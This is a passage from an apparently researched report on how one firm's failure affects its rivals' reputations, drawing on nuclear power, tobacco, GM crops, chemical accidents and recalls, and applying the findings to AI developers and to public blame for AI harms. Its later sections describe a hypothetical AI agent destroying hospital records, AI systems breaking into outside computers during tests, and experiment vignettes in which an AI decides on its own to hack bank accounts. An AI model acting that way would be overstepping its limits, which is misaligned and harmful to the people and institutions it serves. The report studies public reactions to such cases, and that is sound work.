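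In *When Too Much Is Too Much*, a summary for Bocconi University, Snoeren writes that under heavy coverage the effect "even becomes negative", meaning that more stigma made utilities less likely to cancel reactors. In the formula this happens only when coverage is more than 1.27 standard deviations above average, and the highest value in the data is 1.64. There is therefore much stronger evidence that heavy coverage weakens the effect than that it reverses it. Snoeren says the same of utilities with a large nuclear business, but the study found only that they cancelled fewer reactors overall. It did not test whether stigma affected them differently.

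Piazza and Perretti attribute the membership result to identity. They argue that a utility with many reactors sees nuclear power as part of what it is, so it defends the business instead of leaving. But they did not observe how managers saw their companies. A utility with many reactors may just have been better equipped to finish another, although the researchers controlled for years of experience running reactors.

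The measure of stigma is a bigger problem. Piazza counted an article as negative if it challenged nuclear power for any reason. One of his examples reports that experts expected reactor building to end because costs were rising and demand for power was growing more slowly. A utility could cancel a reactor for those reasons regardless of public opinion. The researchers tried to rule out cost as an explanation, but they could estimate it for only 84 reactors, of which utilities had cancelled ten. Estimated costs were about 8% higher for the cancelled reactors. The difference was not statistically significant, but ten cases are too few to dismiss it. Utilities evidently abandoned more reactors after negative coverage, but the study is less convincing that moral disapproval was the reason.

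Local opposition may also have mattered. In another chapter, Piazza reports that utilities cancelled 73% of the reactors that had a protest within 100 miles and 23% of the rest. Cancellation rates were almost the same whether or not there had been an accident nearby (45% against 47%). These comparisons don't control for other factors, and activists may have chosen projects that were already in trouble. In the stigma study, which did control for other factors, protests in the same state were associated with slightly fewer cancellations.

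Piazza and Perretti found that anti-nuclear protest in the surrounding area increased when a utility cancelled a reactor and died down when a utility completed one. A company that gives in may therefore expose the companies that stay in the industry to more protest.

### Tobacco

Opponents of nuclear power feared what might go wrong, whereas cigarettes kill people who use them as intended. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Manufacturers sold filtered and "light" brands as milder, but smokers made up for the missing nicotine by inhaling more deeply or smoking more. No company could offer a safe cigarette, so none could separate itself from the rest of the industry by improving its product.

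The leading tobacco companies also misled the public together. In January 1954 most of them signed *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers that disputed the link between smoking and cancer and promised joint research. Forty years later the heads of seven companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

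Until the 1990s, tobacco companies paid almost no damages. Their lawyers argued that people had chosen to smoke, and juries blamed the smokers. Leaked documents then showed how much the companies had known about the dangers, and attention moved from the smokers' choice to the companies' dishonesty. The companies had acted together, so people had good grounds to blame them as a group. Much of what the big manufacturers suffered was therefore punishment for their own conduct rather than spillover.

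In November 1998 the four largest cigarette manufacturers settled with 46 states that had sought to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising on billboards and close their joint lobbying and research bodies. They raised their prices at once, so smokers paid much of the settlement.

Spillover did reach small companies that had not taken part in the deception. The states passed laws that made any manufacturer outside the settlement put money into escrow for each cigarette it sold, as security against future claims. Even a company founded in 1999, which could have had no part in deceiving the public in 1954, had to set the money aside. One purpose of the laws was to prevent newcomers from undercutting the companies that had settled.

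Liggett, the smallest of the established manufacturers, tried to separate itself from the rest. It had not joined the 1954 advertisement, though its chief executive was among the seven who testified in 1994. In 1996 it became the first cigarette maker to settle with states and smokers. The next year it publicly admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, and agreed to hand over documents about the industry. Other manufacturers went to court to keep those documents secret.

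Liggett's honesty removed part of the blame for the deception. It later joined the national settlement on terms that required it to pay only if its market share grew beyond a set level, and the judge in the 2006 case imposed no remedies on it. Prosecutors and judges could distinguish Liggett from its rivals because they had read the documents and dealt with its lawyers. But its cigarettes were as deadly as before, and smokers kept suing it.

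Philip Morris, the largest manufacturer, changed its name instead. The parent company, which also controlled Kraft Foods, became Altria in 2003, while the cigarette business kept the old name. Critics accused it of hiding its connection with tobacco. The arms makers in Vergne's study drew less disapproval when they had other businesses, and a neutral name might have helped Altria in the same way. But Altria gave up the advantage of owning a food business when it spun off Kraft in 2007. R.J. Reynolds had already separated from the food company Nabisco in 1999. In both cases the food business left and the parent or its successor kept selling cigarettes.

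### Genetically modified crops

Scientists have found no good evidence that eating approved GM crops harms people. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reached that conclusion in 2016 after a long review. Opponents had other objections, including harm to wildlife, interference with nature and the power that patents gave seed companies, and better safety data could answer only some of them.

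The industry's best-known failure involved StarLink, a maize that produced its own insecticide. American regulators had approved it only for animal feed and industrial use because they could not rule out that its protein caused allergies. In September 2000 campaigners announced that they had found it in taco shells that Kraft sold in supermarkets. Kraft recalled the shells, and recalls of about 300 products followed. Federal scientists tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no sign that StarLink had caused the reactions.

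Aventis, which had developed StarLink, took most of the formal blame and withdrew the seed. Farmers who had never planted it sued, arguing that the contamination had lowered the price of all American maize, and settled for $110 million in 2003. The restaurant chain Taco Bell had not developed the maize, but its name was on the supermarket boxes, and it reported lower sales. Shoppers could more easily avoid a brand they knew than a seed developer they had never heard of.

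European resistance cost the industry far more than StarLink did. It grew in the late 1990s, soon after the British government, which had long insisted that beef was safe, admitted that eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" could probably kill people. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. One of the first products lost was a tomato purée from the British company Zeneca, which two supermarket chains had sold since 1996. It was clearly labelled as made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well because it was cheaper than ordinary purée. The chains dropped it in 1999 because GM food in general had become a liability, although shoppers had found nothing wrong with the purée itself.

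Many people associated genetically modified (GM) crops with one company, Monsanto. The American company sold the most widely planted GM traits and sued farmers who saved its patented seed. It had earlier made toxic industrial chemicals and the herbicide Agent Orange. In 1998 it ran an advertising campaign in Britain to win support, but opposition kept growing. Protesters in many countries marched against Monsanto by name in 2013. Bayer bought the company in 2018 and dropped the Monsanto name.

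Monsanto may have drawn some public hostility away from its competitors without protecting them from European regulation. Far fewer people could have named Syngenta or DuPont's seed business, and nobody organized worldwide marches against them. But the halt in European approvals applied to every developer. The German company BASF, which had no part in Monsanto's lawsuits, moved its plant biotechnology headquarters from Germany to the United States in 2012, citing the lack of acceptance in Europe. Anger at Monsanto could also have made the rules stricter, since campaigners found it easier to recruit people against the company than against a method of plant breeding. Nobody can know how Europe would have treated GM crops without Monsanto.

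Food companies could escape the stigma of GM crops more easily than seed companies, because they could change their ingredients. In 1999 Gerber said it would remove GM ingredients from its baby food, although its owner, Novartis, sold GM seed. American shops later sold many products labelled "non-GMO", including salt, which has no genes. Such a label helps the firm that uses it but also implies that shoppers should avoid GM ingredients. Seed developers could not use it without disowning their main product.

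### What made the difference

The three industries differed in ways that affected how much blameless firms paid and what they could do about it.

| | Nuclear power | Tobacco | GM crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accident or routine harm** | Mainly fear of an accident | Routine harm from normal use | One contamination scare, with wider objections to the technology |
| **Visible brands** | Weak, since most customers had one supplier | Strong | Weak for seed, strong for food |
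| **Ease of leaving** | Easier before a reactor was finished | Hard for cigarette makers | Easy for food companies, hard for seed specialists |
| **Could safer conduct remove the stigma?** | In part | No | Only in part |

Brands can limit the spillover of stigma from one firm to another only if people believe the brands differ in whatever caused the alarm. Smokers knew Marlboro from Camel and were loyal to one or the other, but neither maker gained a separate reputation for safety, because both products caused cancer.

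Safer conduct was most likely to reduce stigma in nuclear power, where a reactor that runs for decades without incident is evidence against the main fear. But the word "nuclear" could still cause some alarm. Piazza describes research in which members of the public discussed nuclear fusion, a technology that most of them did not know. The label alone brought the stigma into the conversation, though the participants also argued for the technology's practical benefits.

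### Where AI fits

AI most resembles nuclear power in the fear of a rare but very large accident. A developer that prevents such accidents would address that fear directly and also benefit its competitors. The American utilities could cooperate on safety at little commercial cost. Piazza notes that they operated largely as monopolies until the late 1990s, so a utility that helped its neighbour run a reactor well did not lose customers to it. AI developers, however, compete for the same customers, and a safety method that one shares may also help a rival release its product sooner.

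Opponents of nuclear power in the United States also had many chances to intervene. Piazza and Perretti contrast the American system of public hearings and competing authorities with the centralized licensing of France, Japan and Russia, where nuclear power did not decline in the same way. AI developers don't face local hearings before they release a model, but data centers usually need local permission, which gives opponents of AI an opening much like the one the anti-nuclear movement used.

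The tobacco comparison fits AI where the harm comes from normal use, as with the loss of clerks' jobs. It fails on benefits, since most Americans expect AI to help medical research and few would say anything similar of cigarettes. The comparison would become much closer if documents showed that several developers had worked together to hide a danger they knew about.

GM crops are the closest match to AI in how the technology reaches people. Businesses build AI into other products much as food companies used GM maize, and some now advertise "no AI" as others advertise "non-GMO". A business that buys an AI system can therefore drop it fairly cheaply, but the system's developer cannot. The main GM traits helped farmers control weeds and insects but gave shoppers little noticeable benefit, whereas people who use a chatbot can see what it does for them. That should make AI harder to drive from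 the market, although the Zeneca purée disappeared despite its lower price.

Companies that only develop AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, resemble a utility that owns only reactors. If Piazza's result applies to AI, they will stay and defend the business however unpopular it becomes. Microsoft, Google and Meta have other income and could withdraw a disliked AI product, much as utilities with few reactors were more likely to cancel a planned one. The comparison is limited, because cancelling one planned reactor is a much smaller step than leaving an industry. Leaving may also be getting harder for the diversified companies. Kraft could separate from Altria because cheese and cigarettes were separate products, but a company that has built AI into its search engine and office software cannot separate the AI business so easily.

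## When one firm's failure hurts its rivals and when it helps them

The histories of nuclear power, tobacco and GM crops mix the effects of particular failures with decades of argument about each technology. Researchers can isolate the effect of a single failure when they know the day it became public and can observe many uninvolved firms. They have done this for chemical accidents, product recalls, an emissions scandal and accounting fraud. The uninvolved firms usually lost, but some gained.

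### Two effects, one visible result

After a failure at Developer A, Developer B can lose some customers to spillover and gain others from A. Suppose A and B each supply 100 hospitals. After A's agent destroys patient records, 40 hospitals drop A. Half of them switch to B and half give up on AI agents. Meanwhile, 30 of B's own customers cancel out of fear. B's total falls by only 10, to 90, even though it lost nearly a third of its original customers, because 20 hospitals joined from A. If 20 of B's customers had cancelled instead of 30, its total would not have changed.

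Sales figures and share prices usually show only the net effect of one firm's failure on its rivals. That is enough to test the premise that a failure lowers the others' standing "on balance", but it is a poor guide to the effect of the next failure. Firm B could gain overall from firm A's next failure if more of A's customers switch to B or fewer of B's own customers cancel.

Most early studies found a net loss for rivals. Barnett and King cite Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), who found that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. But Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009) note in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* that Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) found no significant fall in share prices.

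Rivals can lose even when the first company did nothing wrong. In 1982 somebody put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in shops around Chicago, and seven people died. Mitchell (1989) estimated that makers of over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion in value. The public had learned from the poisonings that a stranger could tamper with medicine on a shop shelf.

### Chemical accidents before and after Bhopal

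On 3 December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, killing between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injuring many thousands more. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, called the accident "an industry issue". He had an interest in saying so, but his competitors agreed. A vice president of Dow Chemical later said companies learned from Bhopal that an excellent record would not protect them if another firm had an accident.

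The industry's American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. The association issued the first rules late in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership from 1990. Members had to tell nearby communities about the risks of their plants and work with local officials, and they gave thousands of plant tours. No outside auditor checked whether they followed the rules.

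Barnett and King studied whether Bhopal had made chemical firms more vulnerable to each other's accidents, and whether Responsible Care had made them less so. They compiled a sample of 735 American firms with chemical operations and searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 for fires, explosions, leaks and spills. They found 359 possible accidents and narrowed these to 92 by excluding irrelevant results (such as chlorine burns in swimming pools), accidents that injured nobody, accidents that coincided with other company news, and Bhopal itself.

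For each accident, they added up each other firm's abnormal returns over five days, since the scale of an accident can take several days to emerge. They then estimated how the result varied with the accident and the period. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 1.1% of their value. The loss was about 0.3% before Bhopal and negligible after Responsible Care began.

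Firms in the same narrow line of business as the firm that had the accident did 0.87 percentage points worse than other chemical firms, so investors did not treat all chemical firms as equally suspect. Rivals lost another 0.59 points when a worker died.

The firm that had the accident lost about 1.4% on average over the whole 21 years. That may seem hardly worse than 1.1%, but there is only one culprit and there may be many rivals. As an illustration, take 20 rivals worth $10 billion each and a culprit of the same size:

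- rivals' loss = 20 × $10 billion × 1.1% = $2.2 billion
- culprit's loss = $10 billion × 1.4% = $140 million

The culprit bears about 6% of the total loss. Even at the 0.3% rate from before Bhopal, the rivals would together lose $600 million, over four times as much as the culprit. The comparison is rough, because the culprit's 1.4% loss is an average over all three periods, while the rivals' 1.1% loss comes from only one. Barnett and King also found that large firms lost less than small ones from their own accidents.

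### How much weight the chemical study can bear

The study has 30,751 observations, each pairing an accident with an uninvolved firm, but they come from only 92 accidents. About 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal and 17% from between Bhopal and Responsible Care. If each accident contributed a similar number of firms, roughly four accidents happened before Bhopal and 16 in the middle period. The estimated rise from 0.3% to 1.1% therefore depends on very few accidents.

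The accidents and other factors in the study explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in returns. Barnett and King consider this unsurprising, because share prices respond to much other news in any given week. The effect was small but held up under several changes of method. Still, no firm could have predicted much about its own share price from a competitor's accident.

Leaving out Bhopal also limits what AI developers, who worry most about a single catastrophe, can learn from these results. The study measures how investors reacted to ordinary accidents, most of which killed nobody, before and after Bhopal, but not how much Bhopal itself cost Union Carbide's competitors.

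Barnett and King tested whether losses fell after 1989 because investors were forgetting Bhopal. Adding the time since the disaster to their analysis explained nothing further. But they had no second industry for comparison, so some other change around 1990 could have contributed to the fall.

Barnett and King found that joining Responsible Care did not protect a company from other firms' accidents, since members lost as much as non-members. But accidents at member firms became less damaging to everyone else. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association hurt other firms by 0.81 points more than an accident elsewhere. The programme reduced the loss from members' accidents by 1.08 points, which more than closed the gap.

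Barnett and King suggest that openness made the difference. A city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears, though he still expected accidents. Neighbours who already know the risks learn less from the next accident, so they have less reason to think worse of other plants. The trade association also improved a centre that gave emergency crews information about the chemicals involved. But Barnett and King did not measure how much any company told the public, so their explanation remains a plausible guess. Safer plants are a less likely explanation, because Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that the programme did not cause members to improve their performance.

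### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

In September 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) studied how this affected the other German carmakers in the United States. They used a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares the change in one group's sales with the change in another's over the same period, to remove any rise or fall that affected the whole car market. They combined this with a model of how buyers choose among cars.

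"Firms and Collective Reputation: A Study of the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal" estimates that the scandal made buyers value a car from another German maker $2,057 less on average, and that this drop reduced those makers' annual sales by 34.6%. Several of these companies had long promoted "German engineering" to Americans, so buyers already knew German cars as a category.

In an earlier version of the work, Bachmann and colleagues separated effects that most studies can only observe together. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart sold about 105,000 fewer vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. Damage to their reputation caused most of the loss, and a general move away from diesel added to it. Former Volkswagen customers who bought another German car offset part of the loss.

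The direction of the result is more believable than its exact size. The 34.6% figure compares actual sales with the model's estimate of what the makers would have sold without the scandal. BMW's and Mercedes-Benz's actual American sales fell by far less than a third in 2016.

Buyers who became suspicious of other German diesels had some reason to be. In 2020 Daimler, which owned Mercedes-Benz, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had cheated on diesel emissions. A rival that loses sales after another firm's scandal may be innocent, or it may have done something similar that investigators haven't found yet.

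### The toy recalls of 2007

American regulators issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products in 2007, up from 152 the year before, according to the working paper by Freedman and her co-authors. The published version, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), gives a count of 212 for 2007. Most of the recalled toys contained too much lead, and nearly all came from China.

A toy recall is a useful test of generalization because the dangerous toy is no longer for sale. Shops remove recalled toys at once, and 78% of the toys recalled in 2007 had already gone off the market. If parents then buy fewer toys, they must have drawn some conclusion about the ones that weren't recalled.

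Freedman and colleagues studied monthly sales of toys for infants and preschool children from 2005 to 2007. Manufacturers with no recalls had Christmas sales about 25% lower in 2007 than in 2005. When a manufacturer had recalled a toy, its sales of that type of toy were about 30% lower. Sales of its other types of toy did not fall in the same way, and were better than those of manufacturers with no recalls.

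So a rattle recall seems to have hurt sales of other companies' rattles more than sales of the same company's building blocks. Parents may have thought the danger came from how certain toys were made. They may also not have known which company made which toys, since few shoppers realize that Fisher-Price belongs to Mattel. Large manufacturers may also have spent money promoting their unaffected toys. A study of car recalls by Crafton, Hoffer and Reilly (1981) found a similar pattern. Demand fell for the recalled model and for other makers' cars of similar size, but not for the same maker's other cars.

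If hospitals think as these parents did, the kind of product might matter more to them than the company that sells it. The loss of patient records could then hurt B's agent more than it hurts A's translation software.

The 25% figure is less certain than the pattern, because toys go in and out of fashion and the scare could have affected every group of toys. Freedman and her co-authors note that book sales were flat and video game sales rose by about 43% between 2006 and 2007, so shoppers had not stopped spending. But video games compete with toys for Christmas money, although not much among toddlers. In an October 2007 poll of 2,565 adults, a third said they would buy fewer toys that season because of the recalls, and 45% said they would avoid toys from China, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

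### Rivals that gained from a fraud

Some studies have found that some firms gained from a rival's disgrace. Naumovska and Lavie's *When an Industry Peer Is Accused of Financial Misconduct* (2021) examines the American packaged software industry, where the effect on a rival depended on how similar its products were. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain*, the study covers 242 listed companies between 1991 and 2001 and 16 cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission took action against a company for misrepresenting its finances.

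The researchers measured abnormal returns over three days, starting the day before each announcement. On average, accused firms lost 30.8% of their value, or $447 million, and their rivals lost 1.98%, or $78 million each. Each accused firm had about 76 rivals, so together the rivals would have lost about $5.9 billion, about 13 times as much as the accused firm.

Rivals' results varied widely with how much their products overlapped with the accused firm's. Naumovska and Lavie sorted every company's products into 464 functions and scored each company's overlap with the accused firm from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). As overlap rose from the average of 0.259 to 0.592, a rival's result worsened by about half a percentage point. Beyond that level the losses shrank, and above 0.905 rivals gained. At 0.926 the improvement was 0.8 percentage points, worth about $30 million to a typical firm.

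Companies with moderately similar products fared worst because they were similar enough to the accused firm to arouse suspicion but not similar enough to replace it. Only five or six of the 76 rivals were close enough to gain. Hedge funds and mutual funds bought more shares in the accused firm's closest competitors, while banks and insurers did not. The paper interprets this as a sign that expert investors recognized the likely winners while others sold shares across the whole industry.

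*The spillover effects of financial misconduct on the value of cash* also found that one firm's misconduct can raise or lower the value investors place on its rivals' cash, depending on how similar the firms' products are.

Resemblance to the culprit helped rivals here but hurt them in the car and toy cases, probably because of what failed. False accounts do not make software work any worse, so a customer who needs that kind of program has good reason to buy the nearest substitute. Lead paint is a defect in the toy itself, and a similar toy may well have the same paint, so customers avoid that too. A rival therefore gains customers when its product does the same job but seems unlikely to share the fault.

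The same distinction may explain why companies receive conflicting advice. According to Bocconi University, Naumovska and Lavie recommend that close competitors of an accused firm emphasize how similar their products are. The American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* (2017), reporting on Borah and Tellis's study of car recalls, recommends that similar firms avoid comparisons as soon as a rival has a recall. The first recommendation could be right when the rival is accused of fraud, and the second when its cars are faulty.

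Developers A and B may be alike in both ways. Their agents do the same job, so B is the natural replacement for A, but the agents may also have been trained in similar ways and so share the same fault. B could expect to gain customers if A's executives had falsified the company's accounts, but its prospects would be much worse after the loss of the patient records.

### Famous brands, lesser brands and denials

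Share prices reflect what investors expect customers and regulators to do. Researchers can test customers' reactions more directly in experiments, though the setting is artificial. Roehm and Tybout (2006) ran three experiments, reported in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, on when a scandal at one brand lowers people's opinion of the whole category and of competing brands. A scandal was more likely to hurt opinions of the category when the brand was typical of it, and more likely to hurt opinions of a competitor when people saw the two brands as similar.

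They also tested whether an innocent competitor should deny having the same problem. A denial helped when people already suspected the competitor, but when they did not, it could backfire by suggesting a connection that had not occurred to them. If B announced that its agent had never deleted a patient's record, some hospital managers might start to wonder whether it could. Apologies carry a similar risk for the company at fault. The American Marketing Association reports that advertising an apology after a recall can draw more attention to the crisis.

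In the car study that the association describes, a car line lost $3.8 million in sales a month when concern about a rival line rose by 1%. The effect was most likely among dominant brands and brands from the same country, which fits what happened to the German makers after the Volkswagen scandal.

In one experiment, a food poisoning outbreak at a weaker restaurant chain hurt a wider range of competitors than an outbreak at a famous one. Participants in the study, which is described in Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants*, read about an outbreak at one chain and then said whether they would visit others. An outbreak at a leading chain like McDonald's made them reluctant to visit a direct competitor like Wendy's, but had little effect on lesser-known chains like Hardee's. An outbreak at a weaker chain hurt both weak and strong competitors,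 and even Outback Steakhouse, which doesn't sell fast food.

One possible explanation is that people know a good deal about McDonald's, so they can treat an outbreak there as a problem with McDonald's and very similar restaurants. They know little about a minor chain, so they may fall back on what they believe about restaurants in general. If so, a failure at an obscure AI company could harm the well-known developers. However, the experiment measured what people said they would do, and their caution may not last until they next choose a restaurant.

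### What favours spillover and what favours contrast

Spillover is most likely when firms share the feature that failed, or when outsiders think they do. *Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct* (Paruchuri and Misangyi, 2015) describes how investors might reach that conclusion. They first judge how far one company's misconduct reflects on its industry, and then how far each of the other companies has the same problem. Investors can therefore clear a company even after deciding that the misconduct reflects on its industry. This would explain why one company's misconduct hurts some rivals more than others.

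To escape the harm from a rival's failure, a company needs outsiders to know something specific about it. *Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals* reports that an accusation of fraud did more harm to rivals that investors knew little about. The harm also grew with the severity of the accusation. Parents in 2007 had no way to test a toy for lead at the shop, so even a careful manufacturer would have struggled to prove that its paint was safe.

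A firm's failure does more harm to its rivals when the hazard is unfamiliar. Slovic and Weber (2002), whom Barnett and King quote, observe that a train crash can kill many people without causing much wider alarm, because people understand trains. A small mishap at a nuclear waste store or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people see it as a sign of worse to come. The damage to other firms therefore depends both on how many people the failure hurts and on how much it seems to reveal about unmeasured dangers. The Three Mile Island accident, for example, released little radiation but still led to a regulatory response.

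People also react more strongly when an earlier crisis is fresh in their minds. After Bhopal, Monsanto's director for environmental communication complained that minor spills had become front-page news. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, an Amoco executive similarly said his company was doing fine until Exxon spilled its oil. The University of Mannheim's *New study on capital market response to corporate misconduct* reports that earlier misconduct allegations against other firms worsen the market's reaction to a newly accused one. A developer whose agent fails soon after another developer's may therefore suffer more than if the earlier failure had not happened.

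Rivals are more likely to gain when the cause of the failure is specific to one firm and customers cannot easily do without the product. Customers of a software company that falsified its accounts still need software, whereas a parent can put off buying a toy. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) note that after a recall, managers of a competing brand may not know whether buyers will see their product as better or worse than the recalled one. General Motors apparently expected to look better, because it offered incentives to Toyota's customers when Toyota was recalling cars.

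*Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals* found that rivals gained from a fraud accusation in less competitive industries and lost in competitive ones. When there are few alternatives, each remaining firm will get more of the accused firm's customers. Kang, Thosuwanchot and Gomulya (2022), in *Mitigating industry contagion effects from financial reporting fraud*, add that rivals' losses may be smaller when investors expect them to take advantage of the opening. It is hard to say from this whether an AI company's failure would help or hurt its rivals, since only a few companies build the most capable models but they compete fiercely.

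Developer B's chances with hospitals after the accident would depend largely on whether it could show that its agent differed from A's in a relevant way. Suppose B's agent kept a copy of every file before changing it, and an outside engineer had confirmed this before A's agent failed. A hospital manager could then see that B offered the same service without the same danger. If B made the claim only after the accident, and nobody could check it, she would have little reason to treat B differently from A.

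## Whether people blame the machine, its user or its maker

A hospital manager who reads that A's agent has destroyed another hospital's patient records will probably decide who was at fault before she considers what this means for B. If she thinks the other hospital was foolish to give any software that much access, A may keep most of its reputation, and B's is at little risk. Polls and experiments suggest that people usually blame companies more than software, but the result depends heavily on the incident described and on how researchers ask the question.

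### What the polls can show

In the YouGov poll about AI systems that got into outside computers during tests, 56% of respondents put most responsibility on the company that built and deployed the system, and that share varied little by age (55% to 58%). People over 65 were somewhat more likely than others to choose individual researchers or engineers (21%, compared with 10% to 14%).

YouGov also asked what would prevent such incidents. Of the respondents, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes, 61% wanted stricter regulation of testing, and 42% wanted independent audits before release. Only 24% favoured self-regulation by the industry. Many people who blame one company therefore also seem to want rules that would bind all of them, so another company could face new testing requirements even if nobody in Britain blamed it.

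The reported answers left out "the AI itself" as well as the industry, so the poll cannot show how many people would have blamed the software. It also cannot show whether the 56% thought one company had been careless or that any AI company would have done the same. The poll combines the developer with the deployer, which made sense for these incidents because one company was both.

Another YouGov survey, of 18,000 consumers in 17 markets, distinguished between the company using a chatbot and the chatbot's developer. Research Live's *Brands deemed ‘most to blame’ for chatbot errors, study suggests* reports that 54% held the company using the chatbot responsible for ensuring its information is accurate, while 26% chose the developer. Customers and "no one" got 3% each. If people assigned blame the same way, the hospital would take more of it than A. But the question was about who is responsible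 for keeping a chatbot accurate, which is a little different from who is to blame after a serious harm. A wrong answer from a shop's chatbot is also less serious than a break-in.

Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) bases its title on a March 2026 survey that asked 1,000 American adults to rank four parties by their responsibility for harmful political content made by AI. Only 12% put the platform that carried the content first, but 32% put it second, 34% third and 21% fourth. Its average position was about 2.6, close to the midpoint of 2.5. Despite the title, Americans apparently thought platforms were about as responsible as the other parties on average.

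Questions that force a choice can exaggerate small differences. Suppose each of 100 people thinks A is 45% responsible for the lost records, the hospital 40% and the software 15%. A poll that accepts only one answer would show all 100 blaming A and nobody blaming the hospital. If the pollster asked them to divide the responsibility, the hospital would get nearly as much as A. If they rated each party separately, A and the hospital might both score close to the maximum. The first poll would accurately record people's answers, but the hospital's managers would be wrong to conclude from it that they had escaped blame.

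### When an AI agent chooses its own methods

Most early experiments on blame and AI concerned self-driving cars, robots or simple algorithms. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado ran five online experiments on more recent kinds of AI. British and American participants read about a widely used AI system that hacks into hundreds of bank accounts, then rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

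In the basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to rob a bank. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and Brown's at 45. A second experiment, with about 160 people, compared this story with two others, one in which Brown orders the AI to hack the bank and one in which the AI chooses both the goal and the method. Two more groups read versions that also described the developer's conduct.

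| Story | Blame for user | Blame for AI | Blame for developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | not in story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | not in story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | not in story |
| User orders the hacking, developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer had not tested properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

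People blamed the AI far more once it had chosen the crime, but giving it more independence than that made no difference. When the story included a developer that had not tested properly, the developer got the most blame. Brown's rating fell from 50 to 36, even though this version added that he had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The average ratings for all parties added up to about 123 without the developer and 187 with it, so most of the developer's blame was additional rather than taken from the others.

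However, the developer behaved badly in both versions. It either released a system it knew could attack banks or failed to do tests that experts said could have caught the problem. The experiment shows that people blame negligent developers heavily, but because it included no careful developer, it does not show whether people would blame a developer for an accident that good testing could not have prevented.

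In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, this description lowered Brown's blame from 50 to 28, although participants had not been told to divide a fixed amount of blame. They blamed the tool (79) more than the language model (70). Adding a second piece of software to blame can apparently make the human user seem less guilty.

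### Human-like AI and the company's share

Companies often give AI products a name and a personality. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) examined whether seeing a mind in an AI leads people to blame it more and the people behind it less. "Mind" includes agency, such as planning and making decisions, and experience, such as having feelings.

In the first study, 180 people each read three of five stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among four parties, giving on average 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. This is only a correlation, and people inclined to excuse companies might also be inclined to see minds in software.

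The figure for programmers is much higher than YouGov's 14% for individual researchers and engineers. The different incidents may explain part of the gap, but the question format probably matters too. Someone who holds the company slightly more responsible than its programmers could assign a large share to each in Joo's study, but YouGov would have counted that person only under the company.

The second study varied how human the AI seemed. Some of the 163 participants read about an AI called Tay that decided who got COVID-19 vaccines first and was described as a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and coffee, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. Others read about an AI with no such description. A second pair of stories concerned the censorship of news. This time participants rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. The human-like AI got more blame (3.0 against 2.4), but the company did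 not get less. Its rating was slightly higher (6.0 against 5.6), though the difference was not statistically significant.

Joo's third study again asked participants to divide 100% of the responsibility for a harm. An AI on a video service had repeatedly shown violent clips to a three-year-old, and 101 people split the responsibility among the AI, the company, its AI management team, the programmer and the government. When the AI was presented as "Tony", a fun-loving guitarist, its share rose from 5.8% to 10.2% and the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%.

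The evidence for that fall is weak. Joo used a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in only one direction, and the result was just below the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.045). A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value, putting it above the threshold. Participants also assigned about 30% of the responsibility to the company's management team in both versions, so the company and its team together still had 53% when the AI was Tony. A charming AI might slightly reduce a company's share when people have to divide blame, but Joo's second study gives no sign that it improves anyone's opinion of the company's conduct.

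Other research gives mixed support for the idea that people blame an AI because they see a mind in it. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* describes a study by Shank and DeSanti of seven real incidents, including one in which passport software registered Asian applicants' open eyes as closed. Telling people about the algorithm led them to see more of a mind in the AI, and they then judged its behaviour as more intentional and more wrong. A developer that explains its system after an accident might therefore increase blame on the machine, though it would probably expect the opposite.

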